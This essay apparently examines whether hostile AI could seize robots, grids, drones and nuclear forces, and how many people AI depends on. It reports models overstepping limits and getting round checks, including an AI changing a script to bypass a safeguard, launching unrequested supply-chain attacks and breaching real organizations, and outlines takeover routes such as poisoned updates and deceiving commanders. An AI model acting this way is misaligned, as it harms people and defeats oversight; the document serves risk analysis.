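An AI system would need the owner's permission or a security flaw to operate a robot it didn't own. Researchers have found several serious flaws in commercial robots.

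In March 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre reported that Unitree's Go1 robot dog came with a remote-access service that the company hadn't told buyers about. Anyone with the right key could find connected robots, look through their cameras and steer them. Unitree shut the service down.

That September the two researchers published a flaw in newer Unitree robots, including the G1. Someone within Bluetooth range could take complete control of a robot, and that robot could then infect others nearby without human help. Later that month Unitree said it had finished most of the fixes and would release them soon. It isn't clear how many owners have installed them.

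The short range of Bluetooth limits this kind of attack, because the attacker needs a person or an infected device near the first robot. A flaw in a manufacturer's servers, however, can expose every robot at once. In February 2026 Sammy Azdoufal used Claude to help him work out how his DJI robot vacuum communicated with the company, so that he could steer it with a game controller. He found he could reach about 7,000 vacuums belonging to other people, see through their cameras and view plans of the owners' homes. DJI fixed the flaw on its servers, which protected all the vacuums without any action by their owners.

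Industrial robots have had flaws too. In 2017, researchers from the security company Trend Micro and the Polytechnic University of Milan showed that they could make an ABB robot arm work slightly inaccurately without its operator noticing. ABB released fixes. The researchers found only 28 industrial robots directly exposed to the internet, but also tens of thousands of exposed industrial routers, some of which could give access to more robots. Factories have connected a lot more equipment since then.

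Software updates may be the quickest way to take over many humanoids. AgiBot and Unitree make about three quarters of the humanoids shipped, according to ChinaTechNews. An attacker that could send a false update from both companies' servers might reach most of the world's humanoids without breaking into each one. But the update would have to get past any checks the robots make before accepting it, and owners could disconnect robots that behaved strangely.

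### How well AI models control robots

An AI system with access to a robot still has to make it do something useful. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) tested how much an AI model helps people with this. In August 2025 eight of the company's staff, none of them robotics experts, spent a day in two teams of four trying to make robot dogs fetch a beach ball. Only one team could use Claude. It completed seven of the eight tasks, and the other team completed six. On the tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long.

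Claude helped most with connecting a computer to the robot and its sensors. The team without Claude believed some incorrect online advice, gave up on the easiest method and eventually needed a hint from the organizers.

The team with Claude also had an accident when it told its robot to walk at one meter a second for five seconds, without realizing that the other team's table was less than five meters away. The robot headed for the table until the event's organizer grabbed it and switched it off.

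Ten months later, *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) reported a test in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried the programming tasks alone. A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot and approved the model's commands. On the four tasks that both human teams had completed, Opus 4.7 took 9 minutes 35 seconds, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 for the team without it.

Opus 4.7 still couldn't get the robot to fetch the ball. Its program moved the robot behind the ball, but the robot then pushed too clumsily to bring the ball back. The human teams' programs had also failed. People succeeded with a handheld controller because they could see the ball going off course and adjust the next push. A researcher with more robotics experience later wrote a program that worked, so the robot was physically capable of the task.

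Opus 4.7 wrote programs for the robot instead of choosing each movement as it happened. That avoids the delay of a model reasoning about each movement, but whoever writes the program has to anticipate what might go wrong. In the first experiment, Claude's team trained its software to look for a green ball, which the robot had trouble finding on green artificial grass.

Andon Labs, the company behind the AI-run shops, tested models that choose a robot's actions as it goes along. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) had language models control a robot vacuum on tasks involved in delivering butter in a household, such as finding the package most likely to contain the butter and waiting until someone had taken the butter before leaving. For comparison, people steered the same robot in the same way from a computer (*LLM robots can't pass butter*). The people scored 95% on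 average, while the best model scored 40%. A Google model with extra training for robotics did no better.

In one run of Butter-Bench, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was controlling a robot that couldn't connect to its charger while its battery was running down. The model produced pages of jokes about an existential crisis instead of a solution. A robot that can't recharge itself soon becomes useless, though newer models would probably do better on the test because AI improves a lot in a year.

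Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that its Gemini Robotics model, controlling robot hands, succeeded in 79% of attempts, on average, at six difficult tasks such as packing a lunch box and folding an origami fox. But the model had first trained on 2,000 to 5,000 demonstrations of each task. A hostile AI system that took over a robot in a stranger's house wouldn't have thousands of demonstrations to learn from.

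Epoch AI found in its 2026 review of robotics that this limitation is common. Developers usually train a robot for a specific task in a specific setting, and rarely show that it can handle new objects, places or tasks. Robots are also typically 3 to 10 times slower than people. Epoch AI points out that a robot can make up for this by working 20 hours a day, but that would amount to only about two to seven hours of human work.

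### Brains or bodies

Cotra thinks humanoid robots aren't very useful yet mainly because their software isn't good enough, while Brooks and Lee attribute this more to the robots' bodies. If Cotra is right, one software update could make existing robots much more dangerous, but if the bodies are the bigger problem, somebody would have to build better robots first, which would take longer and be harder to hide.

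Teleoperation can test this, because a person takes the place of the robot's software. The Butter-Bench vacuum did more than twice as well when people steered it as when software did. That supports Cotra, at least for finding things and moving around. But the vacuum had no hands, and Brooks worries most about hands.

A test of 1X's household humanoid, Neo, supports Brooks and Lee. In October 2025, Wall Street Journal reporter Joanna Stern watched it do chores while a company employee steered it with a virtual reality headset. Neo took over a minute to fetch a bottle of water from a nearby refrigerator and five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher. The employee presumably knew how to load a dishwasher, so the robot or its controls caused the slowness.

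In his 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks argues that robots lack a good enough sense of touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors. He describes an experiment in which a person took about four times as long to pick up and light a match after an anesthetic numbed their fingertips. Many companies hope to teach robots dexterity with videos of people working, but a video doesn't record what the people feel. Having more copies of an AI study the same videos can't supply the missing data.

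This may mean robots would be slow rather than useless, since the person with numb fingers eventually lit the match. Robots might also use other sensors in place of touch, as driverless cars use lasers to measure distances that people judge by eye. Cotra would like to know whether anyone could build a great robot hand for $100 million. If they could, the obstacle would be cost, which mass production might reduce. If nobody knows how, building more robots won't be enough. Lee himself thinks cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most tasks, perhaps if people fitted machines with bigger knobs.

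Lee is more concerned about repairs. A human body can work for decades and heal a cut finger, while a robot may stop working when one elbow motor wears out. Suppose every robot breaks down once a week and a technician can repair ten robots a week. A million robots would then need 100,000 technicians. If the robots ran for a year between breakdowns, about 2,000 technicians would be enough.

Lee's main example is Starship, which makes delivery robots. He visited its robots at George Mason University about six years before his discussion with Cotra, and wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. The company is far bigger now, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Lee can't say exactly why, since the hardware already worked. He suspects that making the robots reliable and easy to repair took a lot of engineering, and that low profits gave the company little reason to expand faster.

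Starship's experience shows that a working robot can take years to spread, but low profits wouldn't necessarily hold back robots that could do many jobs. An AI system that wanted robots in order to gain power might not care about profits, although it would still have to pay for the robots.

I think robots struggle to get around unfamiliar places mainly because of their software, while they struggle with skilled manual work mainly because of their hands and reliability. A hostile AI system could therefore probably do more with today's robots as AI improves, but it couldn't make them capable of an electrician's work by improving their software alone.

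### What a hostile AI population could do with them

If a hostile AI population took over every civilian robot it could reach tomorrow, driverless cars would be the most immediate danger. In 2016 a man with a truck killed 86 people in Nice, so several thousand cars under hostile control could plausibly kill thousands of people before their operators or the police stopped them. The cars could also block roads that ambulances needed.

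The other robots would do less direct harm. Factory arms could injure workers and ruin products, and stopping warehouse robots could delay millions of parcels. An attacker could use robots' cameras to spy on their owners or find out when a building was empty. A humanoid robot inside a laboratory might be able to unlock a door or damage equipment, which could be more useful to an attacker than thousands of robots elsewhere.

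All this could do serious harm, but it's hard to see how it could lead to a takeover without military drones or other weapons. Even if there are now 70,000 humanoid robots, that's only about one for every 70,000 people of working age. They belong to many different owners, their batteries run out within hours, and people would stop charging them once the attack began.

The number of humanoids would have to grow enormously to change this. One for every 100 working-age people, a ratio similar to the one in *AI 2027*, would be 50 million. Bank of America expects companies to ship 1.2 million humanoids by 2030, according to The Straits Times. IDC expects over 750,000 that year, according to UDN's *IDC上半年全球人形機器人出貨量近2.5萬台*. If shipments reached either figure in 2030 and then doubled every year, the total would not pass 50 million until 2035 or 2036, even if none wore out.

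Shipments of humanoid robots are now more than doubling each year. Counterpoint Research expects over 50,000 in 2026, about three times its 2025 figure, according to The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot*. If shipments kept tripling every year, they would reach a million a month around 2031. *AI 2027* has them reaching that rate at the end of 2028.

Smaller numbers of robots would be more worrying if the robots could do more, such as complete 95% of ordinary manual jobs in a building they had never seen, or work for a year without a repair. Robots that could repair one another would be more worrying still, because people could no longer disable them by refusing to fix them.

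## Gaining control of weapons and infrastructure

A takeover would probably require weapons, or control of something everyone depends on, such as electricity. A few thousand hostile driverless cars could kill a lot of people, but that probably wouldn't be enough. An AI system could gain control by breaking into the computers that run the machines, as in Ord's story, or the owner could put it in charge, as in the handover view. Better computer security helps prevent break-ins, but it doesn't protect against an AI system that an army has chosen to trust.

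### What hackers have done to machines

Stuxnet, a computer worm that security researchers discovered in 2010, is the best-known case of software damaging machinery. It fooled operators at Iran's Natanz nuclear plant and made centrifuges there spin at speeds that damaged them, probably destroying about 1,000 of roughly 9,000. Iran replaced the destroyed centrifuges and went on enriching uranium.

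The attack required a lot of human help. The worm's makers, reportedly the US and Israeli governments, needed detailed knowledge of the plant and are said to have practiced on similar centrifuges. The plant's control computers weren't connected to the internet, so somebody had to carry the worm inside, perhaps without knowing it. An AI system without a body could write such code, but it would still need somewhere to test it and someone to carry it in.

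In December 2015, hackers remotely cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Months earlier, they had sent infected emails to employees of the power companies, which let them steal passwords and study the control systems. On the day of the attack, they used the operators' own controls to disconnect about 30 substations, while some operators watched the cursor move across their screens. US prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.

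The hackers had also disabled equipment that staff would have used to restore power remotely. So the staff drove to the substations and closed the circuit breakers by hand, and the power was back within about six hours. More than two months later, the control centers still weren't working fully.

The Ukrainian attack is the more worrying precedent for disembodied AI, because the hackers didn't have to go near a substation. But they mostly switched equipment off rather than breaking it, so people could switch it back on.

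Code can also break grid equipment. In 2007, researchers at Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a 27-ton diesel generator using only computer commands. Power companies can wait years for a new large transformer, so an attack that destroyed hundreds of them would be far worse than the one in Ukraine. No known cyberattack has caused nearly that much damage to a grid.

### How well AI can break in

AISI, the British institute whose agents tried to trick a programmer into accepting malicious code, also runs simulated attacks on computer networks. One simulation has 32 steps, from exploring a company's network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The model completed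 22 steps on average. A later version finished in 6 of 10 attempts.

The simulation was easier than a real attack. The model started with access to a network that nobody was defending, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended companies, but couldn't tell whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

Some models also attack targets they weren't asked to attack. In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra did this more often than OpenAI's earlier models. The test involved supply-chain attacks, which plant malicious code in software the target relies on. With OpenAI's hacking safeguards turned off, Astra completed an unrequested attack in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

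Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that, in a different simulation, Astra received 34 serious flags across 54,218 tasks and Sol received 73. In one flagged case, Astra changed a script to get around a safeguard. Good behavior in one setting doesn't show that a model will behave well in another, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a similar warning.

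Models from Anthropic, Meta and Google have also broken into real organizations during tests. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had breached three organizations during misconfigured tests. A malicious software package that Mythos 5 created ran on 15 systems.

Clear instructions don't always prevent this. According to OpenAI, the instructions in AISI's July incident identified the simulated networks that agents could attack and named several systems as off limits. Some agents still targeted real people.

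### From the office to the machinery

Breaking into a power company's office computers doesn't by itself give an attacker control of its power stations. The office computers handle email, bills and staff records, while separate computers open breakers and run turbines. Well-run companies put barriers between the two, and some control networks have no outside connection.

An intruder who gets past the barriers still has to understand the machinery. Two plants may use different equipment, or connect the same equipment differently, so an attack that works at one may do nothing at the other. Plants also have safety devices that don't depend on a computer, such as valves that open when the pressure gets too high.

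AISI tests part of this with a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", a seven-step attack on an industrial control system (Help Net Security, *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*). Mythos Preview failed it in April, but it got stuck on the ordinary computer network, so the result was weak evidence of how well it could attack machinery. AISI reported that the later version finished in 3 of 10 attempts. AI can therefore sometimes get from the ordinary network to the machinery when nobody is defending the network. The simulation doesn't test whether an AI could keep control once engineers started pulling out cables.

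An attacker can sometimes stop machinery without gaining control of it. In May 2021, criminals locked office computers at Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half of the fuel used on the US East Coast. They never controlled the pipeline itself, but the company shut it down as a precaution, and gas stations across the Southeast ran out of fuel before it restarted five days later.

A large AI population would be most useful for attacking many places at once. The hackers in Ukraine spent months on three power companies. A million skilled copies could study thousands of companies at the same time, including the peculiarities of each plant. Suppose S substations go down, each takes a repair crew h hours to visit and reconnect, and there are C crews. Restoring the power then takes about:

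S × h ÷ C hours

If an attack shuts down 30 substations, and 10 crews need two hours at each one to restore power, the work takes six hours. With 3,000 substations and 100 crews, it takes two and a half days, which a modern city can survive without electricity. But if the attack destroyed equipment that took months to replace, extra crews wouldn't help much, and a city would be in desperate trouble after three months without power.

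A country can survive severe damage to its grid. By mid-2024, Russian missiles and drones had knocked out about half of Ukraine's generating capacity, and Ukraine kept fighting. However, its neighbors sent equipment and electricity, which they couldn't have done if their own grids had failed too.

Power companies could also choose to put AI in charge of the grid. Ordinary software already adjusts power stations' output every few seconds to match demand. If a company let an AI system operate the breakers as well, the system wouldn't have to hack in. The company could take back control as long as it still employed people who could run substations by hand. That might be harder in the United States than it was in Ukraine, because American grids rely more on automation.

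### Drones and ground robots

Armies have handed more control to software in drones than anywhere else. Ukraine planned to buy about 4.5 million small drones in 2025, as well as 15,000 ground robots, which mostly carry supplies and wounded soldiers. In July 2025 a Ukrainian brigade said that Russian soldiers had surrendered to its drones and ground robots with no Ukrainian infantry present.

People still make most of the decisions. A pilot typically steers a small drone over a radio link or a long fiber-optic cable while watching video from its camera. Because jamming can cut the radio link, some drones have software that keeps following the target after the pilot chooses it. According to a 2025 report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, this software raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. An army would then need one or two drones per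 hit instead of five to ten.

An AI system could do a drone pilot's job without a body. *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, 2023) describes the 2020 assassination of Iran's top nuclear scientist with a remote-controlled machine gun. The operator was over 1,000 miles away, much farther than most drone pilots are from their targets, and AI corrected for a delay of more than a second and a half. But people had to smuggle the gun into Iran and put it beside the road.

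Drones need people nearby too. In Ukraine, a crew member usually attaches the explosive by hand shortly before takeoff, and the battery lasts for minutes rather than hours. Larger drones need even more people. The US Air Force said in 2011 that keeping one Predator in the air around the clock took about 168. If an AI system took over a fleet of drones in flight, it could do a lot of damage with the weapons they were carrying, but the drones would soon need more fuel and munitions, and the people who supply them would know that the drones had attacked the wrong side.

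It's also hard to take over millions of small drones from the internet, because many of them are never connected to it. To jam or steer them by radio, an attacker would need a transmitter near each one. Corrupting the software before the drones left the factory would probably work better, although Ukraine's drones come from many manufacturers. Intercepting a drone's video is easier than controlling the drone. In 2009, US forces found that militants in Iraq had recorded video from American drones with $26 software, but the militants couldn't fly the drones.

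Maas and colleagues ask whether autonomous weapons could kill a million people within a few years, across several regions of the world. They discuss an estimate by Anthony Aguirre, who suggests that a small lethal drone might cost only $100. If half of the drones fail and delivering them doubles the price, the cost of killing 100,000 people is:

100,000 × 2 × $100 × 2 = $40 million

At that rate, killing a million people would cost $400 million. Maas and colleagues still doubt that drones will cause a catastrophe on this scale soon, partly because armies couldn't get enough of them. They cite a 2019 forecast that the world's armies would buy about 2,000 attack drones over the next decade. Ukraine's order for 2025 was more than 2,000 times as large, although its drones were much smaller and cheaper. So production is a much weaker obstacle than it looked in 2023. An attacker would still have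 to arm, transport and launch millions of drones before the victims took shelter or fought back.

Governments could remove some of these obstacles by giving autonomous weapons to their own armies. The main US rule, Defense Department Directive 3000.09 (revised in 2023), requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each shot. Senior officials have to review many such weapons before the military develops them and again before it uses them. The deputy defense secretary can waive the review if the need is urgent, and the department can rewrite the directive without asking Congress.

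Some exceptions are sensible, such as the automatic guns that navies have long used against incoming missiles. A gun that can only defend one ship poses a very different danger from a million drones that can search a city for targets.

### Tanks, ships and aircraft

Most tanks, warships and fighter planes still have people inside who would notice if the vehicle stopped obeying them, but their computers can be easy to break into. In 2018 the US Government Accountability Office reported that military testers had found serious security weaknesses in nearly all the major weapons under development that they tested. In one case, two testers got into a weapon's computers within an hour and had full control of them within a day.

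An AI system could fully control a weapon's computers and still be unable to fight with it. Someone has to refuel an Abrams tank about every 265 miles, and a crew member loads each shell by hand. An AI system that broke into the tank's computers could probably disable it but couldn't use it in combat.

If an AI system disabled every American fighter plane, the United States would be much weaker, but the system still wouldn't have an air force. It would benefit only if it had other forces of its own or an alliance with another country.

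Armies may give AI a larger role in the fighting itself. Maas and colleagues mention a 2020 contest in which an AI system beat a human F-16 pilot in all five simulated dogfights. But even an excellent AI pilot needs people to maintain the plane and load its missiles. Even if generals trusted an AI system, it would have to fool those people, persuade them to keep working or replace them with robots before it could be sure of controlling an air force.

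### Nuclear forces

Nuclear missiles depend less on supply lines. They already have fuel and warheads, and a nuclear war could kill most of its victims before any equipment needed repair. Maas and colleagues therefore think nuclear weapons combined with AI are much more likely to cause a global catastrophe than autonomous weapons alone.

Breaking into the systems that control nuclear weapons looks very difficult, at least in the United States. The equipment is isolated from ordinary networks, and some of it is very old. The Air Force used eight-inch floppy disks in part of its nuclear command system until 2019. Launching a missile also requires several officers to check a coded order and act together.

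A malfunction is more likely to stop a launch than to cause one. In 2010, a hardware fault at a base in Wyoming interrupted contact between launch officers and 50 nuclear missiles for most of an hour, but none launched. An attacker might be able to cause a similar fault without being able to fire the missiles. But new equipment could introduce new weaknesses, and outsiders know much less about nuclear security in countries such as Pakistan and North Korea.

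Governments could also give AI authority over nuclear weapons, but the United States, Britain and France said in 2022 that they would keep people in control of decisions to use them. Biden and Xi made a similar statement two years later. Russia wasn't part of either announcement. It inherited a Soviet system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", which was built to retaliate even if an attack had killed the country's leaders. By most accounts, if the system detects signs of nuclear explosions, it lets officers in a bunker launch. Outsiders can't check how much of it is automatic.

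The digital rights group EFF argues that much of the danger is easy to avoid by not giving computers the ability to launch devastating weapons. It adds that governments need safeguards against AI that impersonates the people who give the orders. I think EFF is right about launch authority, but the safeguards are much harder to achieve. A president who refuses to let AI launch missiles can still make a terrible decision because of what an AI system has told her.

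### Misleading the people in command

Military computers have already given false warnings of attacks. In November 1979, American warning screens showed a huge Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had entered the live system. The military launched fighter planes before officers checked with the radar and satellite stations, which had detected nothing.

Four years later, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five. An AI system trying to start a war could have shown him hundreds of missiles.

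But it would also have had to fool the radar stations. Suppose a false warning has a 10% chance of getting past each of three checks. If the checks are independent, it gets past all three one time in 1,000. If all three rely on the same compromised AI system, it could get past them as often as one time in ten. Using AI to combine information from many sensors might therefore make commanders easier to deceive, even if it helps them in ordinary circumstances.

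AI could also impersonate people. In 2024, an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong sent criminals about $25 million after a video call in which the other participants, including the company's chief financial officer, were fakes. Nuclear orders should be harder to fake because they depend on secret codes as well as a familiar face and voice. A fake general might have more success with requests that don't need codes, such as moving a patrol closer to the border.

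An AI adviser might gain control without deceiving anyone. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) warn in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* that officials might come to rely on an AI system's advice so much that they carry it out with little thought, which would leave the system in charge. In a possible example, the Israeli magazine +972 reported in 2024 that officers sometimes spent only about 20 seconds on each person that an AI system called Lavender had marked as a target in Gaza. The Israeli army said its analysts had to check every target independently.

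Bad advice could be very hard to detect if it was only slightly wrong. Commanders would discover within half an hour that a warning of incoming missiles was false. But if an AI system overstated an enemy's strength by 10% in every report for two years, as human intelligence agencies have sometimes done by mistake, they might build more weapons and give the system control of them. In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 gets its robot factories in much this way.

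### Language models in war games

In 2024, Rivera and colleagues tested how five language models behave when they are in charge of imaginary countries. In each simulation, the same model ran eight countries for 14 simulated days. Each country chose from 27 actions, which ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. The researchers ran each of three opening situations ten times.

All five models escalated at first, and none reliably de-escalated later. When the game opened peacefully, about 0.2% of the actions chosen by GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were nuclear, while GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 chose none. The figure was 7% for GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI hadn't trained to follow instructions or avoid harm. All five are now long out of date.

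Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model led a fictional nuclear power against one of the others or a copy of itself. Every turn, both sides announced an intended action and then secretly chose their actual one. The models played 21 games, totaling 329 turns.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Three choices led to all-out nuclear war, but only one, by Gemini, was deliberate. To simulate accidents, the game sometimes made an action more extreme than the player intended, and this turned two of GPT-5.2's smaller escalations into all-out attacks.

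GPT-5.2 also behaved very differently when games had a deadline. It lost all of its open-ended games against other models, mostly because it held back. With a deadline, it won 75% of its games and used nuclear weapons in every one. A company that tested it only in open-ended games might have concluded that it was too peaceful.

The rules help explain the violence. The side that escalates further usually gains territory, and a big enough lead wins the game. The victory conditions don't include civilian deaths, so a model that refuses to use nuclear weapons may lose, although in a real crisis its refusal might save millions of people. The scenarios also put pressure on the players, for example with a warning to one that its opportunity might not come again.

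Small changes to the instructions can make a big difference. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of Rivera and colleagues' experiment with a small model from the French company Mistral. They added fewer than 50 words to instructions of about 1,800, telling the model to write down ways to de-escalate before it acted. Its average escalation score fell by 57% and it stopped using nuclear weapons. This is reassuring if careful people write the instructions, but a reckless officer could presumably make a model escalate more just as easily.

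The games are weak evidence about what would happen in a real war. No government is known to have given a language model the power to launch nuclear weapons, and a real leader who got alarming advice could consult other people. Neither study had people play the same game for comparison. But Payne mentions earlier research in which language models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the US and China, so we shouldn't assume that models would be as cautious as people.

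The games are even weaker evidence about takeover, because every model played for its own country, not for AI. They are a reason not to put language models in charge of a crisis, but they don't suggest that the models would join forces against us.

### Which weapons could threaten civilization

Nuclear weapons are the only existing weapons that could plausibly wreck civilization within a day. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a war between the US and Russia could kill more than five billion people, mostly because smoke would block sunlight and ruin harvests. The amount of smoke is very uncertain. The RAND team expects that some people would survive, but civilization could still collapse.

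Engineered diseases might be as deadly as nuclear weapons, but an AI system would probably have to get someone to make them, since no arsenal of them exists for it to take over. A power failure could threaten civilization if it lasted for months and affected most of the world. Drones are more useful for controlling people than for killing everyone, so they matter most in a takeover, especially if robots can arm and repair them.

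Governments could learn a lot about how reachable these weapons are before an attack. AISI plans to test AI against simulated networks with active defenders. Power companies could go further and let AI systems attack a full working copy of a control center while the staff tried to stop them. The companies could also practice restoring a region's power with every control computer switched off. If AI systems rarely reached the machinery, or crews could always reconnect the substations within a day, a long blackout would look much less likely.

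Armies could test officers who handle nuclear weapons by secretly adding false warnings to exercises and counting how often the officers recognized them as false. They could then compare officers who relied on one AI system for all their information with officers who could also telephone a radar station. Most of the results would have to stay secret, but a government could tell its allies and rivals whether its officers had passed.

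The best test for drones would be how long a unit could keep fighting without human help. If robots could load explosives, change batteries and replace broken parts for a month, whoever controlled the software would have something close to an army. The people who supply the drones could still stop a war by refusing to work if all the drones were on the ground by the next morning.

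## How many people AI depends on, and whether people could switch it off

An AI system that seized a fleet of drones would need people to arm the drones and to keep its own computers running. How well this protects us depends on how many people AI needs, how soon it would fail without them, and whether anyone could switch it off in time.

### What keeps a data center running

Nobody has tested how long AI systems would keep running if everyone suddenly died, but past breakdowns give a rough idea.

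Without people, the electricity grid would probably fail within days. Software does much of the work of matching supply to demand, but people deal with the faults. In August 2003 an alarm program failed at an Ohio power company. Over the next two hours several power lines touched overgrown trees and switched off, and the operators didn't realize how serious the problem was. The failures then spread until about 50 million people in the US and Canada had lost power. An AI system in the control room might have noticed the problem in time, but people would still have had to trim the trees.

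When a data center loses grid power, batteries typically carry the load for a few minutes while diesel generators start. The fuel tanks often hold enough for one to three days, after which somebody has to deliver more. When Hurricane Sandy flooded the fuel pumps at a Manhattan data center in 2012, staff and customers carried diesel up 17 flights of stairs in buckets.

A cooling failure can stop the computers much faster. A rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips gives off about 120 kilowatts of heat, as much as 40 electric kettles. If coolant stops flowing, the chips have to shut down within minutes. Cooling problems forced Google and Oracle to turn off machines in London on the day in July 2022 when Britain first recorded a temperature above 40°C.

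The chips themselves last much longer. Meta reported on 54 days of training its Llama 3 model with 16,384 H100 chips, during which faulty chips and chip memory interrupted the work 220 times. If every interruption had meant the loss of a chip, about 9% would fail each year. The share still working after t years would be:

0.91^t

About half would be left after seven years. This estimate is too pessimistic about the chips, because a restart fixes some faults, but too optimistic about the data center, because one broken pump can stop a whole row of machines.

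Chip production would stop almost at once. When a winter storm cut the power to Samsung's chip factory in Texas in February 2021, the factory needed more than a month to recover, even though its workers were available. The most advanced factories also rely on circuit-printing machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, using parts from thousands of suppliers. Mines around one small town in North Carolina supply most of the very pure quartz for the vessels in which manufacturers melt silicon.

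A strike by power workers would threaten AI systems much sooner than a strike by chipmakers, because the systems could lose electricity within days but could go without new chips for years.

### Self-sufficient AI

At the start of 2026, Cotra proposed self-sufficient AI as a milestone, partly because people couldn't agree on whether "artificial general intelligence" already existed. To reach this milestone, an AI population must be able to keep making copies of itself indefinitely without people, not just run the existing machines until they break.

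The AI systems would have to repair their power supply and buildings, probably with swarms of robots. At first they could grow by making their software more efficient, so that more copies could run on the same chips. Eventually they would need to mine quartz, make chips, and build new data centers and power stations. They would also have to find new materials when the old sources ran out, and protect themselves from dangers such as geomagnetic storms.

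The milestone depends on what people have built as well as on how capable AI is. A very capable AI system wouldn't be self-sufficient if people still repaired all the power stations. Cotra considers this an advantage of her definition, because she expects companies to automate their work as soon as AI can do it. She doubts that regulations, habits or physical bottlenecks would delay this by more than a couple of years within the AI industry. She also expects a period when nobody is sure whether AI has become self-sufficient, because a few people still do some of the work and it isn't clear whether machines could replace them.

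### The disagreement between Cotra and Lee

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. In Cotra and Lee's 2026 discussion, Lee puts the chance of it existing within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens.

One reason for the gap is the unwritten knowledge of workers in chip factories. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. His reason is that thousands of workers know details such as which settings prevent a problem on one particular machine.

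Cotra replies that companies will already have trained AI systems to do these workers' tasks, since automating them is profitable. She also expects AI to get much better at learning unfamiliar jobs. It could read the textbooks, do the work badly at first and improve by trial and error.

TSMC's experience in Arizona gives some support to each of these views. The company delayed its first factory there by about a year, blamed a shortage of skilled workers, and sent experienced technicians from Taiwan. One of its executives said that by late 2024 the factory was producing a slightly higher share of usable chips than similar factories in Taiwan. TSMC had transferred its know-how within a few years, but it relied on people who already had it.

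If everyone had died, AI systems would have no people to call on for help. But they might have time to experiment, as long as they kept the power on. If 9% of their remaining chips failed each year, more than 60% would still work after five years, but only 15% after 20. The AI systems could survive if they restarted the factories within five years, but probably not if it took decades, as Lee thinks it might.

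Lee also suspects that robots made of steel and plastic may never be as durable as people. He says that airplanes outperform birds in many ways, but that nobody is close to building a machine that is as energy-efficient as a bird and can land on a branch.

Cotra thinks superintelligent AI might manage without ordinary robots by developing microscopic machines that copy themselves, and she finds it hard to give this a very low probability. Lee agrees that AI would probably find some solution eventually, but thinks it could take decades. Such machines are possible, since bacteria already copy themselves, but we can't infer from bacteria how soon anyone could design a microscopic machine that repairs a power station.

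### The last 1% of the work

Having written about driverless cars, Lee is wary of assuming that the last few tasks will be automated soon after the rest. About ten years ago, he says, Waymo's software handled 99% of cases correctly, but it was very hard to predict when it would reach 99.99%.

The difference between completing 99% and 99.99% of repairs matters a lot for machines with nobody to help them. Suppose a power network needs 1,000 repairs a day. Robots that complete 99% of them leave ten faults unrepaired every day, or 3,650 a year, while robots that complete 99.99% leave one every ten days.

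The remaining work is also spread around the world. If a robot at a mine in Chile needs help, somebody has to be at that mine. Suppose AI depends on 100,000 sites, each with one person on duty at all times. There are 168 hours in a week, so with 40-hour shifts the sites need:

100,000 × 168 ÷ 40 = 420,000 people

They would need that many even if each worker had only ten minutes of work a day, so automating 99% of the work doesn't remove 99% of the workers. AI systems could manage with fewer if they let a broken mine sit idle until a traveling repair crew arrived, but they couldn't do that with a broken cooling pump.

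### Why the number of people matters

Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain today's AI population. She would like somebody to map all the jobs, machines and power plants involved, and to track how many people could disappear without affecting AI. Even with such a map, the number of people would depend on how indirect a contribution counts. A power station engineer should clearly be included, but it's less clear whether the farmer who grows the engineer's food should be.

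Cotra says that whether AI needs a million people or a thousand matters a great deal for judging the threat. Once AI needs only thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced workers or willing defectors could be enough.

If AI depended on 30 million people, about one in every 270 people on Earth would have to cooperate with it. If it depended on 10,000, only one in 800,000 would have to, and they could all live in a single town, where machines could guard them. But a government could also evacuate one town much more easily than it could remove 30 million people from jobs all over the world.

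The workers might not need much training either. Cotra suggests a weaker milestone, in which unskilled people wear cameras and earpieces so that AI can tell them what to do. Lee thinks this could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do at a reasonable cost. But he expects such a society to need tens of millions of workers, and hopes they wouldn't accept it.

Cotra says she is imagining thousands of people working alongside millions of robots. Lee still thinks that's far too few people, because the jobs left for them would be in so many places.

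An earpiece also wouldn't help much with skills that experienced technicians have never managed to put into words.

### What ten years of doubling would mean

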